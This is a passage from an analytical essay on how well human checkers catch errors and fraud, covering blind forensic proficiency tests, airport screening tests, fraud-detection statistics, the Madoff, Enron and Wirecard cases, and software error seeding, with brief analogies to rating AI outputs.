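A second examiner normally checks each comparison and can see what the first one concluded. In the blind test cases, Neuman and colleagues found only one recorded consultation since 2018 prompted by a disagreement between examiners. Houston also runs blind verifications, in which the second examiner can't see the first one's notes but knows the verification is blind. Of the 40 that Hundl and colleagues counted, eight led to a consultation because the examiners disagreed. The comparison is rough because the cases were different, but it fits the finding that audit managers and seniors missed fewer errors outside their speciality when they worked separately.

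### Why most laboratories don't do it

In 2014, only 10% of US forensic laboratories ran blind tests, down from more than 20% in 2002. The share was 39% among federal laboratories and 5% to 8% among state and local ones. Mejia and colleagues discussed the reasons with laboratory directors and quality managers at a meeting in Pittsburgh in 2018.

Many of the obstacles are practical. Examiners know which drugs usually turn up in which neighbourhoods, so whoever makes the tests has to know this too. Houston's laboratory deals mainly with one police force, but the laboratory in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handles evidence from more than 100 agencies. An officer may tip off a friend in the laboratory. Some laboratories' software can't mark a case as a test without showing the mark to everyone. Someone also has to keep false results away from prosecutors and national databases.

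Laboratories also have reasons not to look for errors. Practitioners in many forensic disciplines have historically claimed to make none, and a court can order a laboratory to hand over its test results. A director who starts blind testing may therefore give defence lawyers evidence that they couldn't get from a laboratory without such tests. Houston publishes its results, but many people at the meeting thought this might be impossible where they worked. Examiners may be easier to persuade. A survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, found no strong opinions overall, but those whose laboratories already had blind tests viewed them more favourably. They may have got used to the tests, or laboratories with willing staff may be more likely to adopt them.

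In *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, Peterson and Gaensslen (2001) estimated that a blind DNA test costs between seven and 50 times as much as a declared one. They sent out ten tests in their first round. One laboratory recognised its case as a test, and two cases were never finished. They recommended putting off a national programme until it was clear whether other quality controls could do the same job. A later article from the same project, *The feasibility of external blind DNA proficiency testing. I. Background and findings* (2003), compares the advantages and estimated costs of four designs. The project also considered randomly reanalysing real cases, a form of back-check that needs no invented evidence.

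Houston's costs look far lower. In 2018 it spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind tests, nearly all of it on blood samples, and $28,000 on declared tests. These figures leave out labour, though, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Houston also makes its own test cases for its own laboratory, whereas the DNA project had to arrange them with police agencies and laboratories around the country. For a single laboratory with a cooperative police force, the Houston figures are probably the better guide.

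### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airports run a much larger programme of hidden tests, called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener can then check the real bag. The software also displays a message if the screener misses the threat. Screeners know that the system exists but not which images it will alter.

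Inserting false images both measures detection and changes it. Suppose, for illustration, that one bag in ten million contains a real bomb and the software adds a false one to one bag in a hundred. Screeners would then see an apparent bomb in about 1% of bags, which should weaken the prevalence effect. The programme therefore probably makes them better at finding real bombs that resemble the pictures. But the detection rate it measures applies only while the false images continue, so an airport that measured 80% and then switched the software off could not expect to keep that rate.

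The software can test only how people read X-ray images. Covert testers carry real objects through the checkpoint, so they also test metal detectors, body scanners and hand searches. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoint staff in 67 of 70 attempts. The department did not publish the full results. The testers were trying to beat the system, so the 96% miss rate is a poor estimate of how often staff miss a knife that a passenger forgot to unpack. It may better indicate how often staff would miss a well-prepared attacker, although most attackers would not know the procedures as well as testers who have studied them.

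High scores on projected images and poor results in covert tests could both be accurate. A screener who recognises nearly every gun in the picture library may still miss an object that isn't in the library or never goes through the X-ray machine.

### As hard as the maker can make it

Test makers can sometimes set problems that they couldn't solve themselves. In 12 of Houston's bullet comparisons, the test maker had forgotten to mark the bullets with invisible ink or the ink had rubbed off. The firearms manager re-examined the bullets and couldn't tell which gun had fired them. With the ink, the test maker would have known the answer however faint the gun's marks on the bullets were.

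People who make blind tests can only include difficulties they have thought of and can reproduce. Houston's firearms staff used guns from their own collection, guns the police were about to destroy, and colleagues' guns, but these did not cover everything seen in real cases. The staff also chose hard comparisons on purpose, so the share of inconclusive answers may be higher than in ordinary work. A blind test can therefore be too hard or too easy to represent the job, even if nobody recognises it as a test. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument, because failing is good evidence of a problem but passing doesn't guarantee accurate results in the field.

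Small programmes are also slow to show that errors are rare. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent cases without a mistake. Houston's firearms section was getting one blind case a month in 2018, and at that rate 300 cases would take 25 years.

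## Statistics on how frauds are discovered

A laboratory can add invented cases to its own work, but it is hard to plant a fraud in a real company's accounts to test the auditors. Researchers have instead collected frauds that came to light and worked out who found them. External auditors found only a small share of these frauds, although the counts leave out much of what auditors do.

### What fraud examiners report

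The largest collection of these statistics comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Examiners investigated these cases, which came from 143 countries and territories, between January 2024 and September 2025 and submitted the details. The median loss to the employer was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

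Tips led to the first discovery in 43% of fraud cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation, found 15%, and managers reviewing their departments' work found 13%. External auditors found about 2%.

The share of frauds discovered by external auditors has barely changed. The accounting firm CSH reports that in the 2024 edition, internal and external audit together accounted for 17% of discoveries and internal audit alone for 14%, which leaves about 3% for external auditors. The American Genius, a business news site, gives 3.0% for an earlier edition, apparently that of 2014. A fall from 3% to 2% could be mostly due to rounding.

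Outside firms audited the financial statements of 83% of the victims, but most of the frauds were not the kind these auditors mainly look for. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. In a large company, a theft of $104,000 is usually far too small to be material. The frauds that external auditors did find were larger, with a median loss of $334,000, against $138,000 for those revealed by tips. They had also lasted longer, typically 18 months. Both differences are to be expected, because external auditors visit once a year and look for large errors.

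The survey also credits only whoever found the fraud first, so an auditor gets no credit if an employee reports it a week before the audit. It includes only cases where someone called in an examiner who then chose to submit the case. ACFE accepts that its cases don't represent all occupational fraud.

### Who exposed large corporate frauds

A fairer test of external auditors would look at frauds big enough to mislead investors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied such frauds between 1996 and 2004 at large US companies, those with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits. American law firms sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a company's share price, so these lawsuits should miss few frauds that became public. The researchers then removed weak cases, such as those dismissed by a court or settled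 for less than $3 million, which left 216. Strictly, these are all alleged frauds, because companies settle before a verdict.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board. The other 152 were:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
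|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other public bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% | 7.6% |

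The figure for short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall, is partly a guess. Only five openly exposed a fraud. Dyck and colleagues credited them with 17 more because short selling had risen sharply in the months before the news broke, but some of those investors may just have heard rumours. The figure for employees could be too low, because employees may have secretly tipped off journalists. Neither problem affects the count of 16 cases for auditors.

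Auditors have better access to a company's books than anyone else on the list except employees, so lack of information can't easily explain their low share. They also have little to gain from exposing a fraud. Half of the auditors who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed by another outsider. There were only 16 cases, and the companies were in deep trouble, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were punishing their auditors. But in nine out of ten cases where an auditor left after exposing the fraud, the company had started the change.

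Employees who exposed frauds often fared worse. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities cut. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. An American who reports a fraud against the government can claim 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers, and such claims are most practical in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others, although there were only 17 healthcare cases.

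The share of frauds exposed by auditors also rose after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the regulation of auditing, from seven of 114 (6%) to nine of 38 (24%). Several other things changed at about the same time, including auditors' fear of being sued, so the law may explain only part of the rise. Still, the rise suggests that weak incentives caused part of the earlier shortfall. This explanation fits Gold and colleagues' experiment, in which auditors were less willing to report errors in an office that looked for someone to blame.

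### A share of an unknown total

The 10.5% is the auditors' share of the frauds that outsiders exposed. Nobody knows how many other frauds there were, so we can't conclude that auditors catch one large fraud in ten.

Auditors' share of known fraud discoveries can be the same whether they are poor or rather good at stopping fraud. Suppose 100 frauds came to light and auditors exposed ten of them. If another 200 stayed hidden, auditors exposed ten out of 300, or about 3%. If auditors also made companies abandon 300 other frauds before publishing their accounts, they stopped 310 out of 600, or more than half. Their share of the known discoveries is 10% in both cases.

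Estimates of total fraud losses often rely on opinion, because some fraud is never discovered. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025), employees and board members reported known fraud losses of just over 1% of their companies' revenue. Respondents overall estimated that a typical US public company loses 2.5%. Fraud examiners in the 2026 survey estimated that organisations in general lose 5%.

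### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

A better estimate of the total comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. The firm collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, while journalists and short sellers were searching its client list for another fraud like Enron's. The researchers counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny, which nobody had foreseen, couldn't have deterred them.

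The share of companies with an exposed fraud is the share that commit fraud, p, multiplied by the chance that a fraud comes to light, h. Writing 1 for Andersen's former clients and 0 for other companies, the ratio between the two groups is

other companies' exposed share / Andersen clients' exposed share = (p₀ × h₀) / (p₁ × h₁)

The left-hand side is observable, and the researchers wanted to find h₀, the normal chance of detection. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more or less likely to commit fraud than other companies, so p₀ and p₁ cancel. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, so h₁ equals 1. The ratio is then h₀. For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, the normal chance of detection would be one third.

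The result depended on what the researchers counted as fraud:

| Measure | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 47% |
| Cases in which the SEC took action over accounting or auditing | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues think the experiment works best for the first two measures, because a new auditor is likely to notice false accounts but has no role in uncovering, for example, price fixing. Their best estimate from these two measures is that 33% of fraud is exposed (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). Exposed securities fraud affected roughly 3% of large listed companies in an average year. Dividing that by 0.33 gives about 10% (interval 7% to 14%) for exposed and unexposed fraud together.

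The 33% estimate assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. It surely missed some, so the estimate is too high. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of those frauds, the normal chance of detection would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. The alarm after Enron probably increased scrutiny of other companies too, which would also make the 33% too high. The researchers therefore call their figure for undetected fraud a lower bound.

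The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If they had been one and a half times as likely, the normal chance of detection would be about 50% instead of 33%. The researchers compared 483 Andersen clients with 1,792 other companies in the three years before 2001. Auditors had exposed fraud at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of the others. Andersen's clients had corrected their accounts slightly more often (16.4% against 13.7%), but the difference could be due to chance.

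Counts of exposed fraud can't show whether Andersen's clients were ordinary, because a lax auditor's clients might commit more fraud and have less of it exposed. The researchers therefore also used two scores that measure suspicious patterns in a company's figures, whether or not anyone has accused it of wrongdoing. Andersen's clients did not score worse on either. Earlier research had found that clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, massaged their profits more, but a separate comparison of Texan companies showed no significant difference. This is decent evidence that Andersen's clients were ordinary, though the scores are also imperfect at detecting fraud.

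False alarms could also distort the estimate. A nervous new auditor may insist on correcting figures that the old one could reasonably have defended, and shareholders may then sue. Each such case would make fraud look more common among Andersen's former clients and the normal chance of detection look lower. The researchers can't rule this out because they couldn't prove intent in cases that never reached a verdict.

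The estimate has also changed since a 2014 draft, in which Dyck and colleagues reported that only a quarter of frauds come to light and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud. Both figures are close to the edge of the later intervals, so the revision changed the emphasis more than the finding. It seems safe to say that well under half of such frauds normally come to light, but the specific figure of one third is less certain.

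The 29% is the most useful of the four results for judging auditors, because it suggests that they normally expose less than a third of the frauds they would expose if they had good reason to suspect the client. The programmers who found a vulnerability only after a warning improved in a similar way. But most of Andersen's clients got an auditor who was new as well as suspicious, and a new auditor has no earlier approval to defend. The experiment can't separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of changing auditors.

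### The profession's reply

Auditors object that these statistics measure them against a promise they never made. Dyck and colleagues quote the chief executive of one of the four largest accounting firms, who said that investors seem to mistake an audit for an assurance of a company's financial health. The objection is reasonable for ACFE's 2%, since most of those frauds were thefts too small to matter to an audit. It also applies to some of the large frauds. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, fixed prices with its rival Christie's and kept this from shareholders, but broke no accounting rule. But 132 of the 216 large frauds led to a correction of the accounts or something similar. Even if all 16 of the auditors' discoveries were among these, auditors exposed only 12% of the cases that were most clearly their responsibility.

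Audits may also deter fraud, because a finance director who expects an auditor to check the sales figures has a reason not to falsify them. In ACFE's survey, victims with externally audited accounts had a median loss of $100,000, a third less than the $150,000 for those without. But organisations that pay for audits also tend to have other safeguards, and a code of conduct was associated with an even larger difference (50%). A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses, so the differences probably largely reflect how well the organisations were run. The comparison also includes only organisations where a fraud took place, so it can't show whether audits prevented fraud.

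The strongest reply is that auditors get misstatements corrected before the accounts come out. These corrected misstatements lead to no investor losses, lawsuits or news stories, so they appear in none of these statistics. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their 2010 sample leaves out frauds that somebody caught early or prevented. Auditors' working papers record many of the errors they find, but even a full count would not show how many were frauds, because an auditor who gets a figure corrected may never learn whether the error was deliberate. Similarly, an AI developer who judged raters only by the errors users later complained about would give them no credit for the errors they had removed.

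This reply gives auditors more credit, but it doesn't make published accounts more reliable. The Andersen study included only frauds that had already survived an audit. However many others the auditors had stopped, the estimate is still that about one in ten of the companies whose accounts investors were reading were committing fraud.

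## Case reports on Madoff, Enron and Wirecard

Case reports can show how a fraud got past the people who were checking, which a count of discovered frauds can't. Investigators have worked this out in detail for three of the largest frauds, at Bernard Madoff's investment business in New York, the Texan energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. In each case somebody raised specific suspicions before the collapse, but the people with the power to follow them up did not stop the fraud.

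### Madoff's missing trades

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying departing clients with other clients' money, until he confessed to his sons in December 2008. He told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and limited the risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. Their statements showed steady gains, but he made none of these trades. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* puts the scheme at $65 billion, including the invented profits.

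The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then investigated why the regulator had not caught Madoff. The SEC Office of Inspector General published the findings in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), which Kotz summarised for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business and carried out three examinations and two investigations.

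Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, made the most detailed complaint, sending versions of it to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. He called the last one "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and rated a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He argued that the returns were impossibly consistent and that Madoff could not be trading options in the volume he claimed. In 2004 SEC examiners found similar reasoning in another firm's internal e-mails. The firm thought the options exchanges did too little business to accommodate Madoff, and it could not imagine who would be taking the other side of such enormous contracts if he traded privately.

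Consultants from the firm FTI, whom Kotz hired, considered independent confirmation of the trades the most important step in such a case. SEC staff came close to it several times:

- In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps track of the shares each broker holds. They got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In December 2003, examiners in Washington drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator, NASD, for Madoff's trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
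- In 2005, examiners in New York wrote to Barclays, the bank that Madoff said cleared his trades in London. Barclays answered that his account showed no recent transactions and mentioned an affiliate that also dealt with him. Nobody contacted the affiliate.
- In the investigation that began in 2006, enforcement staff asked NASD whether Madoff had held any options on a certain date. He had held none, and they took it no further.

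In May 2006 Madoff testified and gave SEC staff his DTC account number, but they didn't call DTC. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints a passage in which he later told the inspector general's office that he had expected them to call on the Monday and catch him.

FTI's consultants made the comparison afterwards, and the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) gives their results. On 26 January 2005, the firm's DTC account held 90,200 shares of 14 large companies. Confirmations Madoff had sent to one client fund listed 35,682,300 shares of the same companies, almost 400 times as many. The consultants also found that another fund manager had supposedly traded between two and 12 times as many shares as Madoff's whole firm had reported to NASD.

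They call it a significant red flag that would probably have led examiners to the fraud if pursued. Madoff did claim to trade in Europe, and some of the government debt on his statements could have been with foreign institutions outside the SEC's reach. But American shares hardly traded in Europe at the hours in question, so his claim to trade there would not have survived much scrutiny.

The SEC teams lacked relevant experience. Neither the Washington nor the New York team included anyone who specialised in verifying investment returns. Both looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just ahead of his customers' orders. They were looking for a different flaw from the one that was there, like the programmers who reviewed code for good practice and missed a vulnerability. Before Madoff's testimony, enforcement staff asked a NASD official such basic questions about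 options that he advised them to do more homework first.

Kotz found no evidence that improper connections to Madoff had influenced the staff's work. According to *Bernard Madoff and the Solo Auditor Red Flag*, on the anonymous website The Madoff Case, Madoff's audit firm consisted of one working accountant, David Friehling, a retired partner aged 78 and a part-time secretary. The SEC (2009) charged Friehling with pretending to audit the business for 17 years without ever confirming that the clients' securities existed. He also had money invested with Madoff, and he told the accountants' professional body that he did no audits, so that no other accountant would review his work. He later pleaded guilty. Two complaints had questioned the auditor's independence, but the examiners did not look into it, although doing so required no knowledge of options.

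Madoff also used the failed examinations to reassure hesitant potential investors, telling them that the SEC had already examined him. They took this as evidence that his business was sound, although the SEC had never checked whether the trades took place.

### Enron's hedges with itself

Enron concealed debts and losses in special-purpose entities, separate companies set up for one narrow task, such as owning a power station. Such entities are legal and common. Under the American rules of the time, a company could leave an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had invested at least 3% of the value of its assets. The company could then also report its dealings with the entity as dealings with an outsider.

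Enron broke the 3% rule with an entity called Chewco, because Enron's side put up cash to secure part of the supposedly independent money. Four other entities, called the Raptors, had a more basic problem, because Enron was in effect using them to insure itself. Suppose Enron owned a stake in a technology company worth $100 million, and a Raptor promised to cover any fall in its value. If the stake fell to $60 million, Enron reported no loss, because the Raptor now owed it $40 million. But the Raptor would have to pay mostly with Enron's own shares, which Enron had supplied. If Enron's share price fell as well, the Raptor could not pay, which is what happened in 2001.

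A committee of Enron directors, led by the law professor William Powers, investigated these deals and concluded that they had overstated earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year (Powers, 2002, *Report of the Special Investigation*). Neal Batson, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, looked at Enron's accounting more widely. He calculated that six techniques had produced 96% of the net income Enron reported for 2000, and had let it show debts of $10.2 billion instead of $22.1 billion.

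The board's audit committee and Arthur Andersen had both reviewed the deals. Many were with the LJM partnerships, run by Enron's finance director, Andrew Fastow, who could therefore profit at Enron's expense. According to HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron's board*, the audit committee spent 10 to 15 minutes a meeting on them.

Andersen had far more time and knowledge, and some of its people were worried. In February 2001 a group of its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to keep it. An internal e-mail that month suggests concern about how Enron was disclosing the partnerships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. A week later, an Andersen partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosure and would approve the accounts. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to Enron's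 accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron work.

In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In a record of the February meeting, one partner wrote that the fees might reach $100 million a year. Nobody can prove that the money decided the matter, but it gave Andersen a strong reason to accept a doubtful answer. Because of payments like these, reformers have wanted to change who chooses and pays the auditor.

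In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. She explained the weakness of the Raptors and asked him not to have Enron's usual law firm investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals. Lay used that firm anyway. The lawyers agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting and reported that no wider investigation was necessary. Watkins also telephoned a former colleague at Andersen, so her warning reached the auditors. Enron went bankrupt in December.

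The decisive question about the Raptors was what they would pay with if Enron's shares fell. Andersen had advised on these structures and could have answered it from its own files. For Chewco, however, someone had to trace the outside investor's money to its source. Andersen's chief executive testified that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco.

Andersen's spokesman called the Powers report self-serving because Enron's board had picked the committee that wrote it. The directors did have a reason to spread the blame, and Andersen said the committee had rebuffed its attempts to provide information. But the report also criticized Enron, citing "failures at many levels by many people", as quoted in CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). A U.S. Senate report on the board's role describes how Andersen briefed the directors about high-risk accounting, so their auditor had warned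 them.

### Wirecard's trust accounts

Wirecard processed card payments for online businesses. It said that partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines handled payments where it had no licence, and that its share of the income went into trust accounts in Asia. Three such partners accounted for most of its operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that 1.9 billion euros were missing from the trust accounts, and a week later it was insolvent. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reports that all the documents about these accounts were forged. About 50,000 shareholders lost 24 billion euros.

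EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts through the 2018 financial year. The *Financial Times* reported after the collapse that for more than three years EY had not directly asked a Singapore bank about an account that supposedly held up to a billion euros, relying instead on confirmations from the trustee and documents from Wirecard. Wirecard had appointed the trustee and told EY whom to ask, so the trustee's letters were less independent than they looked.

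The *Financial Times* had published doubts about Wirecard since 2015. In January 2019 it reported a whistleblower's allegations of forged contracts at the Singapore office. That October it described billions of euros in payments that one partner had supposedly processed for customers. The reporters, who had no legal power to demand Wirecard's records, tried to contact these customers and found that some no longer existed and others denied ever dealing with the company.

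Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded to the early reports by protecting the share price. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, whom it suspected of manipulating the market. The suspicion was not absurd, because short sellers profit from bad news, but their motive has no bearing on whether a bank account exists, and BaFin could have tried to check that separately. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in 2020. The European markets authority, ESMA, later reviewed the German supervisors and found shortcomings, including that BaFin employees had traded shares in companies BaFin supervised.

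The October article led Wirecard's supervisory board to hire KPMG, another Big Four firm, for a special audit. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) came out at the end of April. KPMG could not verify about 1 billion euros of revenue, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. The NZ Herald reported that KPMG had to rely on screenshots from the partners' systems for the volume of transactions. KPMG had not received the banks' own confirmations for the trust accounts, according to a passage quoted by Schirp & Partner, lawyers who represent investors against EY. KPMG also said it couldn't judge how reliable the confirmations given to EY were.

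KPMG had in effect answered "can't tell", but Wirecard presented that as a pass. Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) stated that no "incriminating evidence" of forged accounts had come to light. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) called the partners' revenues "verified" and cited contracts and confirmations from partners and trustees.

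EY settled the matter during its audit of the 2019 accounts, when it asked the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money by then to confirm that they did. They replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their customer. EY refused to approve the accounts, seven weeks after Wirecard had published its description of KPMG's findings. The auditors deserve credit for finally exposing the missing money, although they could have asked the same question in earlier years.

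EY has said that the fraud was elaborate, involved several parties around the world and aimed to deceive auditors. The German parliament's committee of inquiry, which finished in 2021, had the auditor Martin Wambach review EY's files. He found that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied too much on what managers told it. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator concluded that EY had breached its duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm 500,000 euros and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed ones. It also fined five individual auditors.

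The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers began in Munich in December 2022. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, a dpa news agency report of 3 December 2026, says that the court has held 298 days of hearings and plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though further delays are possible. The agency puts the missing money at 1.7 billion euros, and prosecutors estimate the damage from the fraud at three billion.

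The parties still dispute whether the partner business existed. Braun says that it did and that others diverted its profits without his knowledge. The presiding judge said in September that the court had found no sign of it, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the charges. The former chief accountant denies complicity.

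Wirecard's insolvency administrator sued EY for about 1.5 billion euros in Stuttgart in 2023. Thousands of investors have also claimed damages from EY, but in February 2025 Bavaria's highest regional court ruled that their joint test case could not cover the audit opinions. That ruling was open to appeal. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (November 2026) reported that the shareholders would probably recover nothing.

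### Expertise, independence and the source of the evidence

Lack of expertise explains a good deal of the Madoff case, but much less of the other two. The SEC staff who questioned Madoff did not understand options, which he claimed to trade in the billions of dollars. Enron's auditor, Andersen, and Wirecard's, EY, were among the most qualified in the world. Enron's structures were complicated, but Andersen had helped to devise them. The relevant check at Wirecard was to ask a bank for a balance, which is among the first things a junior auditor learns.

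The evidence of weak independence is clearest for Friehling and strong for Andersen. EY also had a client to lose, but there is less published evidence on whether that affected its judgment. Kotz found no such conflict among the SEC's staff, but they still missed Madoff's fraud, so better incentives alone would not have been enough.

The checkers in the Madoff and Wirecard cases, and in the Chewco part of Enron, all accepted evidence that the party under review controlled. A company's document, like a checker's clean report, is reassuring only to the extent that fraudulent companies are less likely than honest ones to produce it.

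Suppose that 10% of companies are committing fraud, roughly the estimate by Dyck and colleagues, and that 99% of honest companies and 95% of fraudulent ones can produce a convincing bank statement. A checker who sees one should still put the chance of fraud at 9.6%. If the checker instead asks the bank directly, and only 5% of fraudulent companies pass that check, the chance of fraud at a company that passes is about 0.6%. Reading the company's copy more carefully makes little difference if the forgery is good.

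Missing documents are evidence too, even though some honest companies have uncooperative partners. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of honest companies and 80% of fraudulent ones fail to get their bank to answer a special auditor within six months. If the chance of fraud was 10% beforehand, such a failure raises it to 64%. For the same reason, Wirecard's reading of the KPMG report was wrong even if every sentence of its announcement was literally true.

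The Raptors fit this pattern less well. Andersen had most of the relevant facts and accepted a conclusion they did not support. An outside record would therefore have added little, and the audit needed someone willing to say no to the client.

People who check AI work often rely on evidence from the system they are judging. If an answer includes a quotation and a summary of its source, a rater who compares the two learns only whether the answer is consistent with itself. Opening the source separately is more like an auditor confirming a balance directly with the bank. This works only for claims that have an outside record, and a long original argument may not have one.

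### Knowing how the story ended

All three cases became famous because the checks failed, and complaints that turn out to be baseless don't get case reports. The cases can therefore show how checks fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Hindsight also makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the real outcome as more likely than the others did, and many thought they would have said so without being told. Investigators who read Madoff's file knowing that he was a fraud are in the same position.

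An example shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose one investment fund in 1,000 is a Ponzi scheme, and returns look too smooth in 90% of Ponzi schemes and 2% of honest funds. Among 1,000 funds, there will be about 20 honest ones with suspicious returns for every fraudulent one. A regulator who dismisses the suspicion will be right about 96% of the time, and the public will hear only about the other cases.

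Some of the evidence against the SEC does not depend on hindsight. Markopolos named the type of fraud in writing three years before Madoff confessed, and several private firms declined to invest because of the same signs. Their decision was easier than the SEC's because an investor can act on suspicion but a regulator needs proof. However, the SEC had access to the trading records that would have supplied that proof, and the firms did not. By contrast, Madoff's story about waiting for the call to DTC and the NASD official's description of the unprepared staff both came after the scandal broke, and Madoff's is the recollection of a convicted fraudster.

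Hindsight can make an ambiguous sign look clear, but it is a weaker excuse for skipping an easy, decisive check. Smooth returns and a short seller's enthusiasm could both have had innocent explanations. An examiner who had already written the letter to NASD, though, did not need to know about the fraud to send it. Still, the investigators already knew about the fraud when they picked out that letter. The SEC's files must contain many other unsent requests about honest firms, and no one has counted them.

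## Comparing planted errors with errors that survive review

The frauds at Madoff's firm, Enron and Wirecard had got past auditors or regulators several times before anyone exposed them. Experimenters add planted errors after the author has finished looking for mistakes, so nobody has had a chance to catch them before the study's checkers do. People who find 30% of planted errors may therefore find a smaller share of the errors left in real work, though they may find a larger share if the experimenter chose unusually hard errors. Software engineers have studied this problem closely because they hoped to use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain.

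### Estimating how many errors are left

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method, called error seeding, in 1972. Somebody adds known errors to a program, and testers then look for errors in the usual way. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, describes a version in which nobody tells the testers, which makes it a blind test. If the testers find s of the S planted errors and also r real ones, then

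estimated number of real errors = r × S / s

Suppose testers find 70 of 100 errors planted in a program, along with 35 real ones. If they also found 70% of the real errors, the program had 50, and 15 are left.

The probability behind this is the same as for drawing coloured balls from a bag. GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* gives it for the case where every error, planted or real, is equally likely to be found. If the program has N real errors, the chance that s + r discoveries include exactly s planted ones is

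C(S, s) × C(N, r) / C(S + N, s + r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Apart from rounding, Mills's estimate is the N that makes the actual result most likely. It is rough when there are few planted errors. With ten planted errors instead of 100, finding eight, seven or six of them would put the number of real errors at 44, 50 or 58.

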